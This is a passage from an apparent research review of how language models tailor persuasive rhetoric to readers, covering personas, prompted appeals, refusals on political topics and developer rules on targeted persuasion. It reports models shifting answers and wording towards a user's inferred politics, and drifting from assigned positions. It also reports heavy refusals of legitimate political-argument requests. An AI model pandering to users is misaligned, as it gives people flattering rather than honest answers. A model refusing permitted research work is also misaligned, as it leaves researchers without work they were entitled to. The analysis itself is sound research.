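Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) came closer to this by stating the politics of the person asking. When six models were told that this person was a conservative Republican, their answers to political questionnaires moved sharply to the right. A progressive label changed little. Törnberg and Schimmel argue that standard tests of political bias partly measure how models accommodate the person they infer is asking. Answers that already lean left also have less room to move further left. The experiment measured which answers the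 models gave, not how they argued for them.

Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT's wording varied with the user's in real conversations too. They analysed 7,674 political chats and scored how often the user and ChatGPT each used terms associated with conservatives, such as "illegal immigrant", or with liberals, such as "undocumented worker". Scores ran from −1 for entirely liberal wording to 1 for entirely conservative wording. When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was 0.32 points higher on average.

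Bisbee and colleagues treat this as evidence of pandering, but ChatGPT may only be repeating the user's vocabulary, as people often do in conversation. The association was stronger, at 0.42, when they compared different conversations by the same user, so ChatGPT's wording varied even with the same person. A useful test would pair a conservative term with a liberal view, as in "We treat illegal immigrants appallingly." If ChatGPT repeated "illegal immigrants", it would be copying the user's wording rather than adapting to their view.

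### When the model's position moves

A model can also shift away from a position it was told to defend. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), people debated GPT-4o on one of 50 disputed topics for at least ten minutes. The researchers instructed the model to oppose each participant's view. In one group, they also gave it the participant's profile and stated opinions. Afterwards, they had the model rate its own opinion in light of the conversation.

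| Average change on a five-point scale | Participants | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants read a fixed statement | 0.75 | none possible |
| Debate without the profile | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debate with the profile | 0.93 | 1.48 |

The debates changed participants' opinions little more than reading a statement did, while the model's position moved substantially towards theirs. Without the profile, the average gap between participants and the model fell from 3.46 points to 1.71.

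Jiang and colleagues conclude that personalisation amplified the shifts in both the model and the participants. The evidence for this is weak. The model moved 0.29 points further with the profile, but the published spreads imply a standard error of about 0.17, so the difference is not statistically significant. Participants moved 0.06 points further, which is much less than the standard error of that difference.

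Such drift complicates analysis of rhetoric in long conversations. If a model's tenth reply is warmer than its first, the model may have adopted a gentler strategy, or it may have stopped disagreeing. One participant defended compulsory community service by describing how a school requirement had led to a love of volunteering. The model replied that this story "shows how a requirement can spark a passion for volunteering". A classifier counted the reply as a move towards the participant's position, but conceding a point is also an ordinary way to begin a counter-argument. Researchers could check whether the model's position has changed by asking for its conclusion after each reply, in a separate copy of the conversation so that the question doesn't influence the debate.

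Jiang and colleagues also recorded which persuasive strategies the model used, such as logical appeals and questions. But the model argued against every participant's position, so the study had no audience that already agreed with the model for comparison.

### Supplying the target's beliefs

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* used a game in which the persuader had a fixed goal of getting a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target knew only some of the proposals' effects. The persuader was shown what the target knew and wanted in one condition, and had to find this out in the other.

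In one example, the target initially chooses Proposal C, and the persuader wants it to choose Proposal A instead. The persuader can succeed by revealing that A would speed up the development of language models, which the target wants, and that C would make them less safe. But if it also reveals the advantages of Proposal B, the target will choose B. So the persuader has to choose facts that suit this target and withhold others.

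The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 and human persuaders succeeded.

| Target | o3, beliefs and wants supplied | o3, not supplied | Humans, supplied | Humans, not supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program that follows the facts | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People playing assigned values | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

Against the program, o3 used the information very effectively when it had it, but failed to gather it when it didn't. In the games where it had to gather the information itself, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions, compared with 6.1 for human persuaders. It also hurt its performance by revealing more facts, an average of 5.3 per game compared with 2.5 for humans.

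The results with human targets are less certain. When people played assigned values, o3's improvement from 51% to 66% was not statistically significant. The increase from 43% to 94% comes from only 23 games without the information and 18 with it. The researchers excluded 224 of the 370 completed games in that experiment because the target's first choice didn't match the values in an earlier survey. When they relaxed this rule, the difference was no longer significant.

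The clearest result, from the program, shows that o3 can choose facts to suit a target when it can see the target's beliefs and wants. This adaptation is easy to miss when measuring rhetoric, because two messages could have the same tone and percentage of emotional words and differ only in that one omits a fact.

The study doesn't show which appeals o3 would choose for a reader who disagrees. The supplied information combined what the target knew and wanted, and the researchers counted facts and questions, not emotional appeals or appeals to authority. With people who had their own values, o3 revealed about five facts per game in both conditions. If the information helped there, it probably affected which facts o3 chose or how it presented them.

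### The closest test of strategy by audience stance

Few studies directly test how rhetorical strategy changes with the audience's stance. None of the experiments above holds the advocated position fixed, randomly varies whether the reader agrees, and compares the resulting appeals.

The closest study on this topic is *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026). Participants recruited to reflect the UK population by sex and political affiliation gave their opinion of feminism, then talked to GPT-4o about it for up to 12 minutes. In one condition, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to maintain that feminism has not gone far enough, and in another, that it has gone too far. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether GPT-4o had engaged with the reasons each participant gave.

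| GPT-4o argues that feminism has | Engaged when the participant agreed | Engaged when the participant disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| not gone far enough | 95.0% | 82.7% |
| gone too far | 91.7% | 24.5% |

Disagreement reduced engagement by 12 points for one position and by 67 points for the other. Testing only the first position might have suggested that the audience's view makes little difference, and testing only the second that GPT-4o avoids its opponents' arguments in general.

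When arguing that feminism has gone too far, GPT-4o also hedged in 89% of conversations and changed the subject in 55%. In the other condition with an assigned position and in a condition without one, it hedged in 56–66% of conversations and changed the subject in 21–27%. Frantzi and colleagues do not break these figures down by the participant's view, so it isn't clear whether GPT-4o reserved these tactics for people who disagreed.

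The researchers suggest that the model argued less directly because its assigned position conflicted with its own tendencies, though they acknowledge that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for that position. They could randomly assign the model's position but not participants' beliefs, and participants who rejected the claim that feminism has gone too far may also have given reasons that were harder to answer. The instructions told GPT-4o to maintain its position only "if tenable", so it may sometimes have stopped defending it. The experiment tested only one topic and only GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired.

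A written experiment could easily assign the reader's belief at random. The 150 requests for political arguments that Pauli and colleagues used already cover both sides of each issue. Adding four versions of the audience (agrees, disagrees, undecided and not stated) would produce 600 replies per model. Before comparing appeals, researchers would need to check whether each reply still defended the requested position, and how firmly.

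## Giving the model a persona or naming the kind of appeal

Besides describing the reader, which changes how a model persuades indirectly, a user can name the kind of appeal, as in "use emotional arguments", or assign the model a persona, such as a partisan Republican. Naming the appeal has a clear effect on which principles of influence the model relies on, while assigned personalities and ideologies seem to change only the secondary appeals. Few studies measure either effect on the same scale as the effect of describing the reader.

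### Asking for emotional or rational arguments

Half of the template's 600 prompts ask for emotional arguments and half for rational ones. Every other slot is balanced between the halves, so comparing them is a fair test of the effect of naming the appeal. In their 2025 follow-up, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues made this comparison for 12 models, using the 517 replies that annotators had coded for Cialdini's principles.

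| Principle | Share of the 517 replies | More common with |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | 59% | emotional prompts |
| Authority | 45.6% | rational prompts |
| Commitment and consistency | 41.8% | emotional prompts |
| Liking | 27.1% | emotional prompts |
| Scarcity | 8.3% | emotional prompts |
| Reciprocity | 1.9% | no significant difference |

Rational replies relied mainly on authority and social proof. Social proof was even more common in emotional replies. The researchers think emotional replies used it to reassure readers about a decision, while rational replies used it to show what most people do, but they did not code these uses separately.

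The link between rational prompts and authority may arise partly because Cialdini's list of principles has no category for reasoning. A reply that weighs costs against benefits may not match any principle, but annotators can mark it as authority if it cites a scientific body. They could therefore label two replies with the same evidence differently because only one names its source.

The results for individual models are much less certain. The sample contains about 43 replies per model, or 22 for each kind of argument, so a percentage near 50 has a standard error of about 11 points. According to the paper, GPT-3.5's emotional replies used only commitment and consistency, but a different sample of 22 might well include other principles. The paper also says "Claude Sonet" produced no emotional replies to annotate, although the paper's word counts include emotional replies from both Claude 3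 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Why emotional replies scored as more rational

Emotional replies contained more of the LIWC cognition words meant to indicate rational argument. They scored higher in most individual categories, including insight, memory, hedges, certainty and all-or-nothing words such as "always". The researchers call this a paradox and suggest that emotional prompts can produce more complex arguments.

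The choice of categories offers a simpler explanation. Here are two invented arguments against the death penalty:

- "Imagine how you would feel if your brother could never come home."
- "An execution costs the state $3 million. Life in prison costs $1 million."

The first argument appeals to emotion, but LIWC would probably count about half of its words as cognition words. It classes "feel" as an insight word, "would" and "could" as words for a gap between what is and what might be, "if" as tentative and "never" as all-or-nothing. The second argument gives a reason but probably contains no cognition words. The categories cover language about thinking, wishing and remembering, which an emotional appeal needs at least as much as a rational one.

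Causal words, such as "because", are a better sign that a text gives reasons, and the results for them were closer to what the researchers expected. In ten of the 12 models, causal words were most common in replies to either the rational prompts or the baseline, whose prompt differs in more than one way. The emotion categories also had an anomaly, in that rational replies contained more anger words than emotional replies did.

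The annotators could test the claim about complexity by marking whether each of the 517 replies gives a reason or evidence. If emotional replies gave reasons or evidence more often, the researchers' explanation would be more convincing.

### Debating in character

In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, debate 131 everyday moral dilemmas from Reddit. Each debater had a persona with an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. The researchers paired personas that disagreed about who was to blame, let them argue for up to five rounds, and had a model judge score each turn for logos, pathos and ethos.

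Logos was the main appeal for every ideology and personality, while the secondary appeals varied. Libertarian-left personas and those high in openness or agreeableness used more pathos, while authoritarian personas and highly conscientious ones used more ethos.

The dominance of logos is weak evidence about the personas, because the prompts called for reasoning. The first prompt called for a "clear, well-reasoned justification", and every reply had to include a section labelled "Reasoning". A model prompted for a slogan or a plea might have relied less on logic.

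The differences in secondary appeals may also depend on how forcefully the personas were worded. The prompts described a highly neurotic persona as "constantly on edge" and a disagreeable one as immoral, selfish and arrogant. The first prompt also told the models to reflect "every" aspect of the persona in their reasoning. A brief label such as "you are highly agreeable" might have a weaker effect.

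The side a persona took could also explain some of the differences. Libertarian-left personas blamed the dilemma's narrator least, and authoritarian-right personas most. Arguments defending someone tend to appeal to sympathy, while arguments condemning them tend to appeal to duty and authority. Assigning sides at random would show whether libertarian-left personas still used more pathos.

All three appeals weakened during the debates, pathos most and logos least. Liu, Song and colleagues interpret this as a shift to more tempered argument, but the task also changed. The models judged a story in the first turn, then had to justify keeping or changing a numerical rating in later turns, which leaves less room for emotion.

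The personas themselves may also have faded. In *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems*, agents sometimes produced text typical of the opposite of their assigned persona once they were in conversation. The paper also cites earlier work in which assigned personalities showed more clearly in one-off replies than in a collaborative task. A persona that changes a single message may therefore have less effect later in a conversation.

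Libertarian and open personas reached agreement more often, which the paper's abstract presents as persuasive success, but a debater can also reach agreement by giving in. When debates ended in agreement, personas low in openness, agreeableness or extraversion were more likely to end with their original view.

### Playing a partisan

*Comparing the persuasiveness of role‑playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a persona that matches the reader's politics persuades better. GPT-4 wrote as a partisan Democrat, as a partisan Republican or without a role. It argued for and against three claims: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. The researchers randomly assigned 4,955 Americans to read either one message on each claim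 or no messages, then measured their support for the claims on a 100-point scale.

The table shows the average advantage of a role that matched the reader's party, in points. None of these differences is statistically significant.

| Matching role compared with | Messages for the claims | Messages against the claims |
|---|---|---|
| The other party's role | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| No role | +1.2 | −1.3 |

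These results do not rule out a modest benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the first difference runs from about −0.4 to +3.8 points.

Matching roles did better than mismatched ones in two cases: messages claiming that elections are rigged (by 4.3 points) and messages against vaccine mandates (by 3.7 points). On vaccine mandates, the matching role did no better than having no role, so the difference seems to come from the mismatched role making the messages less persuasive. On rigged elections, the matching role beat having no role by 2.6 points, but this result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

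Each result is based on very few texts. GPT-4 wrote three messages for each combination of role, claim and side, which makes 36 with a role and 18 without. One unusually good or bad message could produce a difference on a single claim. The paper describes how its statistical models handled differences between participants, but not how they handled differences between messages.

The role may also have been too subtle to help. The prompt told GPT-4 not to reveal its party, and participants correctly identified the partisanship of the role-playing messages only 46% of the time. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that open party cues might have a stronger effect. They also suggest that GPT-4 may represent partisans inaccurately or stereotypically.

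The role-play prompt also told GPT-4 to choose arguments that a member of the assigned party "would find persuasive". So when the role matched the reader's party, the prompt described both the writer and the reader. The experiment can't separate the effect of assigning a role from the effect of describing the reader, but even together they gave no clear overall advantage.

The experiment measured changes in people's opinions, not in GPT-4's rhetoric, so it doesn't show whether the roles changed the model's appeals. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied a chatbot's style, through its emotional language or apparent personality, in conversations about giving to charity. These variations affected participants' trust and empathy but did not consistently change their donations.

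### A dataset of 190,000 opinions

*Mapping how LLMs debate societal issues when shadowing human personality traits* (Aghazadeh Ardebili and Stella, 2026) presents the largest collection of texts written in character. The collection has 190,000 records from 19 models, with at least 10,000 from each. The models wrote opinions of 250–500 words on vaccines, fake content on social media, the gender gap in science, or stereotypes in science and technology. They wrote either as an AI assistant or as a persona with 17 attributes, such as age, religion, education and Big Five scores.

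The researchers mainly tested whether the texts stay on topic. Despite the paper's title, they do not report how personas change the arguments. They turned each text into a network of related words and found that, in the opinions, topic words such as "vaccine" generally had more connections than other words. The result was less clear in the short summaries of the models' reasoning, where the typical topic word had fewer connections than other words.

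The paper analyzes emotion in one example, opinions on vaccines from male Hindu personas living in Rome with master's degrees. Words associated with trust were unusually common, but words associated with negative emotions were not. Without the same figures for another group, this doesn't show that the persona had any effect. CogNosco Lab's *PENSO Project Observatory*, the research group's own website, describes the main result as a reusable resource.

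Some of the open questions could still be answered with this data. The researchers list one of them, whether highly neurotic personas produce more cautious language. The dataset is well suited to this question because a program assigned most attributes at random, so neurotic and calm personas should be similar in other respects. The program also chose at random between the persona and assistant modes, which should give about 5,000 persona texts per model, far more than the 600-prompt experiment collected. However, the prompts asked for an opinion and did not describe a reader, so this analysis could not test audience conditioning.

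### Comparing the three approaches

The share of anxiety words allows a rough comparison between naming the appeal and describing the reader, because both figures come from the same set of replies. In each of the 12 models, emotional replies averaged at most 0.46% anxiety words. Rational replies cannot average less than zero, so asking for emotional instead of rational arguments raised the share by at most 0.46 percentage points.

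Describing the reader as high rather than low in neuroticism probably raised the share by 0.2 or 0.3 points on average, so the two effects may be similar in size. This applies only to anxiety words, which are closely related to neuroticism, and doesn't show whether the reader's personality changes the use of authority or social proof.

The 517 coded replies could help answer that question, since each also has a known trait and level. But each combination of trait and level has only about 34 replies. The difference between two such groups would have a standard error of up to 12 points, so only a large effect would be detectable.

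The template may also make the audience's effect look smaller than it is. Every prompt specifies the kind of argument, so the model cannot respond to an anxious reader by switching from statistics to reassurance. The experiment measures only how the audience description changes a message whose main strategy is already set.

*Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) compared several other influences using a single list of 40 techniques. The study simulated 6,000 conversations between users and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In some conversations, a prompt told the model to act as a persuasive person and be as persuasive as possible, while in the rest the model answered without that instruction. The table shows examples of large shifts.

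| Influence | Technique | Change in how often it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health as the topic | Encouragement | from 20% across all topics to 53% |
| Instruction to be persuasive | Framing | from 34% to 53% |
| User replies with an anecdote | Compliments | up 16 points |
| Qwen3 instead of the average model | Positive emotional appeal | up 11 points |

Logical appeals were the most common technique even when models weren't told to persuade, appearing in 69% of their turns. Telling them to persuade raised this to 77% and reduced prompts for the user to reflect from about 21% to 4%. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that models told to persuade behave quite differently from models in everyday conversations. Most experiments on audience conditioning tell the model to persuade, so their results may not describe ordinary use.

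The topic seems to matter more than how the user replies. Assuming the four topics contributed equally, encouragement appeared in only about 8% of turns outside mental health. The users' 15 reply styles, such as venting or correcting the model, made little difference overall, with a few exceptions such as the compliments. But the simulated users' traits showed only in their replies, so the experiment did not test the effect of describing them in a prompt. It also combined the persuasive persona with the instruction to persuade, so it can't show which of them increased framing.

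The effects of assigned personas are even harder to put on a common scale. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* scored appeals in debates between models, while the partisan experiment measured human opinions. A judge's pathos score can't be converted into a percentage of anxiety words or points of opinion change.

An experiment could compare all three approaches by asking for the same message under every combination of them. The prompt could describe the reader as highly neurotic, as calm or not at all, and do the same for the writer that the model plays. It could also ask for emotional arguments, ask for rational arguments or name no kind of argument. This gives 27 prompts, and researchers could score all the resulting messages in the same way. The nine prompts that name no appeal would be especially useful, because they let the model choose whether to reassure an anxious reader, frighten them or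 give them the facts.

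## Controversial topics and refusals

A model will write differently about abortion than about a carbon tax, even for the same reader. The topic affects the model's default rhetoric and the stereotypes it draws on for different readers, and may make the model refuse to write at all. Any of these can change the measured effect of the audience, so a result from one set of topics may not hold for another.

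### Default rhetoric

Poungpeth and colleagues started their simulated conversations with 40 questions adapted from popular posts in four Reddit forums, ten from each. When the models weren't told to persuade, logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of turns overall, but the rate varied by forum. It was 82.0% for questions from a forum for simple explanations, 78.0% for marketing and 75.9% for politics. For mental health, it was about 40% if the four forums contributed equally. For mental health questions, the models relied more on encouragement, which appeared in 53.1% of turns.

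The user's reply style mattered less. Factual questions raised the use of evidence by 11.8 percentage points, but logical appeals remained the most common technique across all 15 reply styles.

Politics is probably the most controversial of the four topics, yet the models relied on logic there about as much as they did for marketing. Mental health stands out, perhaps because people in that forum describe distress and ask for support. The forums differ in both subject and type of request, and a question about how antidepressants work might get a very logical answer. Asking the models for an explanation and, separately, for support on each subject would separate the effect of the subject from that of the request.

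Ten questions per forum is also a small sample, no matter how many conversations start from each one. A few unusual questions are unlikely to explain the large rise in encouragement, but they could explain the 6-point gap in logical appeals between politics and simple explanations.

The labels are so broad that almost any helpful answer counts as persuasion. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was both the judge and one of the five audited models, found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 turns. Of the popular human comments on the same Reddit posts, 63.4% contained a technique and 22.6% contained a logical appeal. Part of the difference between models and humans may come from length, because a longer reply has room for more techniques.

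The default rate also affects how large an audience effect looks. If describing a reader as anxious doubles the odds of encouragement, a default rate of 8% rises by 7 points to about 15%, while a default rate of 53% rises by 16 points to about 69%. When researchers publish the rate for each audience on each topic, readers can compare effects in either odds or percentage points.

### Stereotypes that come with the topic

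A model can also associate the same theme with women on one topic and with men on another, as in two pairs of arguments that Pauli and colleagues collected from Llama 3.3.

| Request | Reasons given to women | Reasons given to men |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the voting age to 16 | education, reproductive rights, future female leaders | young men who work and pay taxes should have a say in how their money is spent |
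| Oppose a carbon tax | the household budget, groceries, single mothers | job losses in male-dominated industries |

Money appears in the men's argument about voting and in the women's argument about the carbon tax. Counting words about money across both topics might therefore reveal little difference between women and men, even though the model presented men as earners and women as managers of the household. Averaging over topics can hide a stereotype in this way, though two pairs of arguments are too few to show how common this is.

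### Which requests models refuse

In the 600-prompt experiment, the models completed 9,171 of 11,400 tasks, or 80%. Anthropic's and Meta's models refused most often, along with one small Qwen model from Alibaba. On average, these seven models left at most 53% of their tasks incomplete, a figure that assumes they account for all 2,229 incomplete tasks and the other 12 models for none.

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues counted a task as complete if the reply presented arguments on the topic, even after an initial refusal. They did not check whether the reply followed the rest of the prompt, so a reply that argued for the wrong side could still count.

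An initial refusal can also distort the word counts. "I don't think I should try to change her mind" contains the cognition word "think". If a model adds such sentences more often for neurotic readers, LIWC will record a change in rhetoric that comes from the refusals. Removing these sentences before counting would prevent this.

The paper's main results give completion rates by model, but not by question, position or trait. Readers therefore can't tell from these results whether a model refused one side of an issue more often than the other, for example by agreeing to argue for gay marriage but not against it.

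Pauli and colleagues had the same problem with newer models. All 13 models wrote the everyday messages, but GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 refused so many of the political arguments that the researchers excluded these three models from that test. After also dropping ten of the 150 requests, they had a full set of replies from the other ten models. The results for political arguments therefore come only from models that would write them, and may not apply to the three that often refused.

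Models can also refuse to write everyday messages. In another experiment, Pauli and colleagues wrote an honest and a dishonest version of each request, such as inviting a friend hiking "because" or "pretending that" the user wanted to spend time together. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 35% of the dishonest versions, and the researchers excluded it from that comparison as well. A small change in wording can therefore determine whether a model produces a message to analyse, even when the topic is harmless.

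### Developers' rules on political persuasion

Developers' rules may explain some of these refusals. In a 2024 policy update, Anthropic barred people from using its products to promote a particular candidate, party, issue or position. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) dates the update to May. Many prompts in the 600-prompt experiment, such as those arguing for or against the death penalty, seem to fall under that rule. But a usage policy restricts customers and doesn't show how the company trained its models. Anthropic's policy also can't explain the refusals by Meta's models.

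Anthropic narrowed the rule in September 2025, after users complained that it restricted policy research, civic education and political writing. The new version prohibits voter targeting and deceptive or disruptive political uses. A one-sided argument for a general audience is now more clearly acceptable than the same argument adapted to a group of voters.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, including some for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. These models may therefore not share the high refusal rates of older Claude models. The description doesn't mention legitimate requests that specify the reader's gender or personality, so the test provides little evidence about audience conditioning.

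OpenAI also treats general and targeted persuasion differently. Its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, prohibits content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. Neither developers nor users can override this rule. Models may write a persuasive speech for a candidate if it addresses a broad audience, but not a letter persuading 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. This describes the October 2025 version, which OpenAI has since revised.

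The distinction creates a problem for experiments like the one by Pauli and colleagues, whose political prompts requested arguments "targeting a female audience" or "targeting a male audience". Those words may have caused GPT-5 to refuse requests it would otherwise have answered. Running the same requests without specifying an audience would test this.

A model that follows OpenAI's rule may also write something other than what the user requested. In one of the document's examples, a user wants posts that stir anti-government feeling among young adults in Britain by emphasising their economic worries. In the recommended reply, the model declines and offers posts about personal finance and the economy for a broad audience. If a model wrote such general posts for every group, a researcher who counted them as completed tasks would find no audience effect. The correct conclusion would be that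 the model declined to adapt, not that it was unable to.

In another example, a father of two who is leaning towards one candidate asks the model to change his mind. The recommended reply offers information related to his interests and general arguments for the other candidate, but no tailored persuasion. OpenAI's reason is that people could otherwise avoid the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate. An experimenter whose request to write for "an anxious voter" is refused therefore can't assume that saying "I am an anxious voter" will get around the refusal.

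OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* also limits how people can use the text. It prohibits individualised or segmented campaign messages for distribution, even if a person reviews them first, but allows help with speeches, talking points and slogans that a person will deliver. It defines campaigning as mass messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. An experiment that generates hundreds of segmented messages without sending them is not obviously campaigning, but the page mentions no exception for research. Violations can lead to account restrictions, so researchers should check before they start.

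Written rules can't replace measured refusal rates. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target for future behaviour, and OpenAI does not claim that its models already follow it perfectly.

### How refusals bias the comparison

Suppose a researcher requests 100 messages about abortion and 100 about a carbon tax for a calm reader, then the same 200 for an anxious reader. On abortion, the model uses emotional appeals in 50% of messages to the calm reader and 70% to the anxious reader. On the carbon tax, it uses them in 20% of messages to each reader. The table shows what happens to the average when the model refuses some requests at random.

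| Requests the model refuses | Emotional appeals, calm reader | Emotional appeals, anxious reader | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 of 200 (35%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | +10 points |
| 80% of abortion requests, for both readers | 30 of 120 (25%) | 34 of 120 (28%) | +3 points |
| 80% of abortion requests, for the anxious reader only | 70 of 200 (35%) | 34 of 120 (28%) | −7 points |

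When refusals depend only on the topic, the effect shrinks because most of the remaining messages are about the carbon tax, where the audience makes no difference. When refusals also depend on the audience, the effect reverses because fewer of the anxious reader's messages are about abortion, even though the model still uses more emotional appeals for that reader on abortion. The arithmetic would be the same for refusals that depend on the advocated position, with arguments for and against abortion replacing the two topics.

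The researcher can recover the 10-point difference by calculating the effect within each topic and averaging the two results with equal weight. This works only if the refused requests would have produced messages similar to the ones the model wrote. But a model may refuse the requests most likely to produce emotional messages. In the last row, any number of the 80 missing messages, from none to all, could have contained emotional appeals, so the true difference could be anywhere from −18 to +22 points.

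Researchers should report refusal rates for every combination of topic, position and audience so that readers can judge this risk. They should separately count complete refusals, refusals followed by arguments, and general messages that ignore the audience. Asking for each message several times would also show whether the model always refuses a request or only sometimes.

The main comparison between audiences should use requests that the model answered in every audience version. A comparison between models should use requests that every model answered, as Pauli and colleagues did with their remaining 140. These shared requests may be less controversial than the original set, so the omitted ones are worth listing. Including a model that often refuses shrinks the shared set, but excluding it means the result applies to fewer models.

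### Testing whether audience effects differ by topic

An audience effect that varies by topic is called an interaction. In the table's first row, the average effect of +10 points is wrong for both topics, because the true effects are +20 for abortion and 0 for the carbon tax. A regression that allows for this is

score = β₀ + β₁*A* + β₂*T* + β₃(*A* × *T*)

Here *A* is 1 for the anxious reader and 0 for the calm one, and *T* is 1 for abortion and 0 for the carbon tax. The default rate for a calm reader is β₀ on the carbon tax, and β₂ is how much higher that rate is on abortion. The effect of anxiety is β₁ on the carbon tax and β₁ + β₃ on abortion, so β₃ measures the interaction. In the example, β₀ = 20, β₁ = 0, β₂ = 30 and β₃ = 20.

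The main experiments on personality and gender do not answer this question. Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues combined their five disputed questions, and Islam's messages all concern energy and the climate. Xu and colleagues varied both personality and topic (a smartwatch and flu vaccination), but they used only one message for each version, so a difference between topics could be due to chance.

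The 600-prompt dataset could provide a rough test of whether the effect differs between disputed questions. For each question, each model received eight prompts about a highly neurotic reader and eight about a reader low in neuroticism. If a model's overall effect on anxiety words has a standard error of 0.12 points, the difference between its effects on two questions has a standard error of about 0.38, which is too large to show much about one model. Averaged over all 19 models, the standard error falls to about 0.09, before allowing for refusals. That might be small enough to detect an effect that exists for the death penalty and is absent for climate change, but not a subtler difference.

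Pauli and colleagues' arguments cover more issues, but there are few arguments on most topics. The largest topics are government operations, with 20 requests, and law and crime, with 18. Housing, labour and foreign trade have only two each, one for and one against a single issue. If the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the gender gaps on the two largest topics has a standard error of about 0.32 for one model. That is more than half the largest average gap in Llama 3.3's arguments.

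A new experiment would need about 180 requests per topic to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.3-point difference between the gender gaps on two topics. Each request would have a female and a male version, so the two topics together would require 720 replies per model. The requests should cover many issues within each topic, so that one unusual issue doesn't produce the difference, and should all ask for the same kind of message, so that speeches aren't compared with advice.

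Studies should also have the model argue both sides of each issue, because the audience's effect can depend on the side, as it did when GPT-4o argued about feminism in the experiment by Frantzi and colleagues.

Even a clear difference between abortion and the carbon tax would not show that controversy caused it, since the topics also differ in how personal and technical they are. Testing whether controversy is the cause would require several topics that people rate as controversial and several that they don't. Some of the controversial topics could be nonpolitical, such as whether to eat meat or give birth at home. OpenAI's rule on targeted persuasion covers only political views, so its models may be more likely to adapt messages on nonpolitical topics.

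## Whether adapted messages persuade better

In the largest experiment so far, people changed their views slightly more when a model had information about them, but changing the model's training or instructions usually had an effect several times as large. Some smaller experiments have found clearer benefits from tailoring, mostly when readers rated messages or chose between them. Researchers can also test messages on simulated readers, but these often react differently from people.

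### Political messages with and without tailoring

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 UK adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

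The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversations. The simplest added the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it to the prompt. The other two used this information in training, along with nine demographic and political details such as age, gender and party. One trained the model on personalised conversations, and the other trained a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant.

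Across all three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an average effect of 8.5 points. No method added more than 1 point. The table compares this with other changes.

| Change | Added effect, points | Effect without it, points |
|---|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.29 | 8.3 |
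| Picking the reply most likely to persuade, in open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Using a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained differently | 3.50 | 8.6 |

Picking replies added only 0.63 points in commercial models, so not every technical change beats personalisation by a wide margin. The gain from facts also came with lower accuracy. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

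Strategies based on the listener's psychology did not do especially well either. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to values the listener already holds, persuaded people less than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across the different strategies, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. If that relationship is causal, personalising a conversation adds about as much persuasion as one or two extra claims.

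The experiment may understate the value of knowing the audience, because a model with no advance information could still learn about participants from their replies. The 0.43 points measure the benefit of having the information at the start.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, avoided this problem by including single messages, where the model could not learn from replies. They ran one experiment on immigration and another on how schools should handle controversial topics, with more than 1,800 Americans in each. GPT-4 wrote some participants a generic message and others a message based on details such as their age, religion, job, income, party and ideology, which it was instructed not to mention explicitly.

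Both kinds of message moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 percentage points, with no clear advantage for tailoring. About 310 people read each kind in each experiment, enough to detect a difference larger than about 1.5 points. A gain of 0.43 points would have been too small to detect, so the result is compatible with the one from the UK.

The generic messages also took some account of the reader, because GPT-4 argued against each person's own position unless they began neutral. The comparison therefore measures the effect of adding a demographic and political profile.

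Argyle and colleagues also found that the wording of tailored and generic messages differed consistently, but GPT-4o's one-sentence summaries of their main arguments were very similar. This suggests that GPT-4 mostly changed how it presented its arguments. The summaries left out supporting reasons and examples, though, so the messages may have differed more than the summaries did.

### Experiments that favour tailoring

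Matz and colleagues (2024) ran seven experiments on messages about consumer products, politics and health. According to Xu and colleagues, messages personalised by GPT models consistently did better than generic ones. Readers found them more persuasive, particularly when the messages matched their extraversion or openness, and in some experiments they were also willing to pay more for the product.

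Salvi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 debate people over several rounds. *Sensed but Not Told* reports that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent. This result alone does not show that the information helped, because GPT-4 might also outperform people without the information. The direct test of tailoring compares GPT-4's debates with and without the information.

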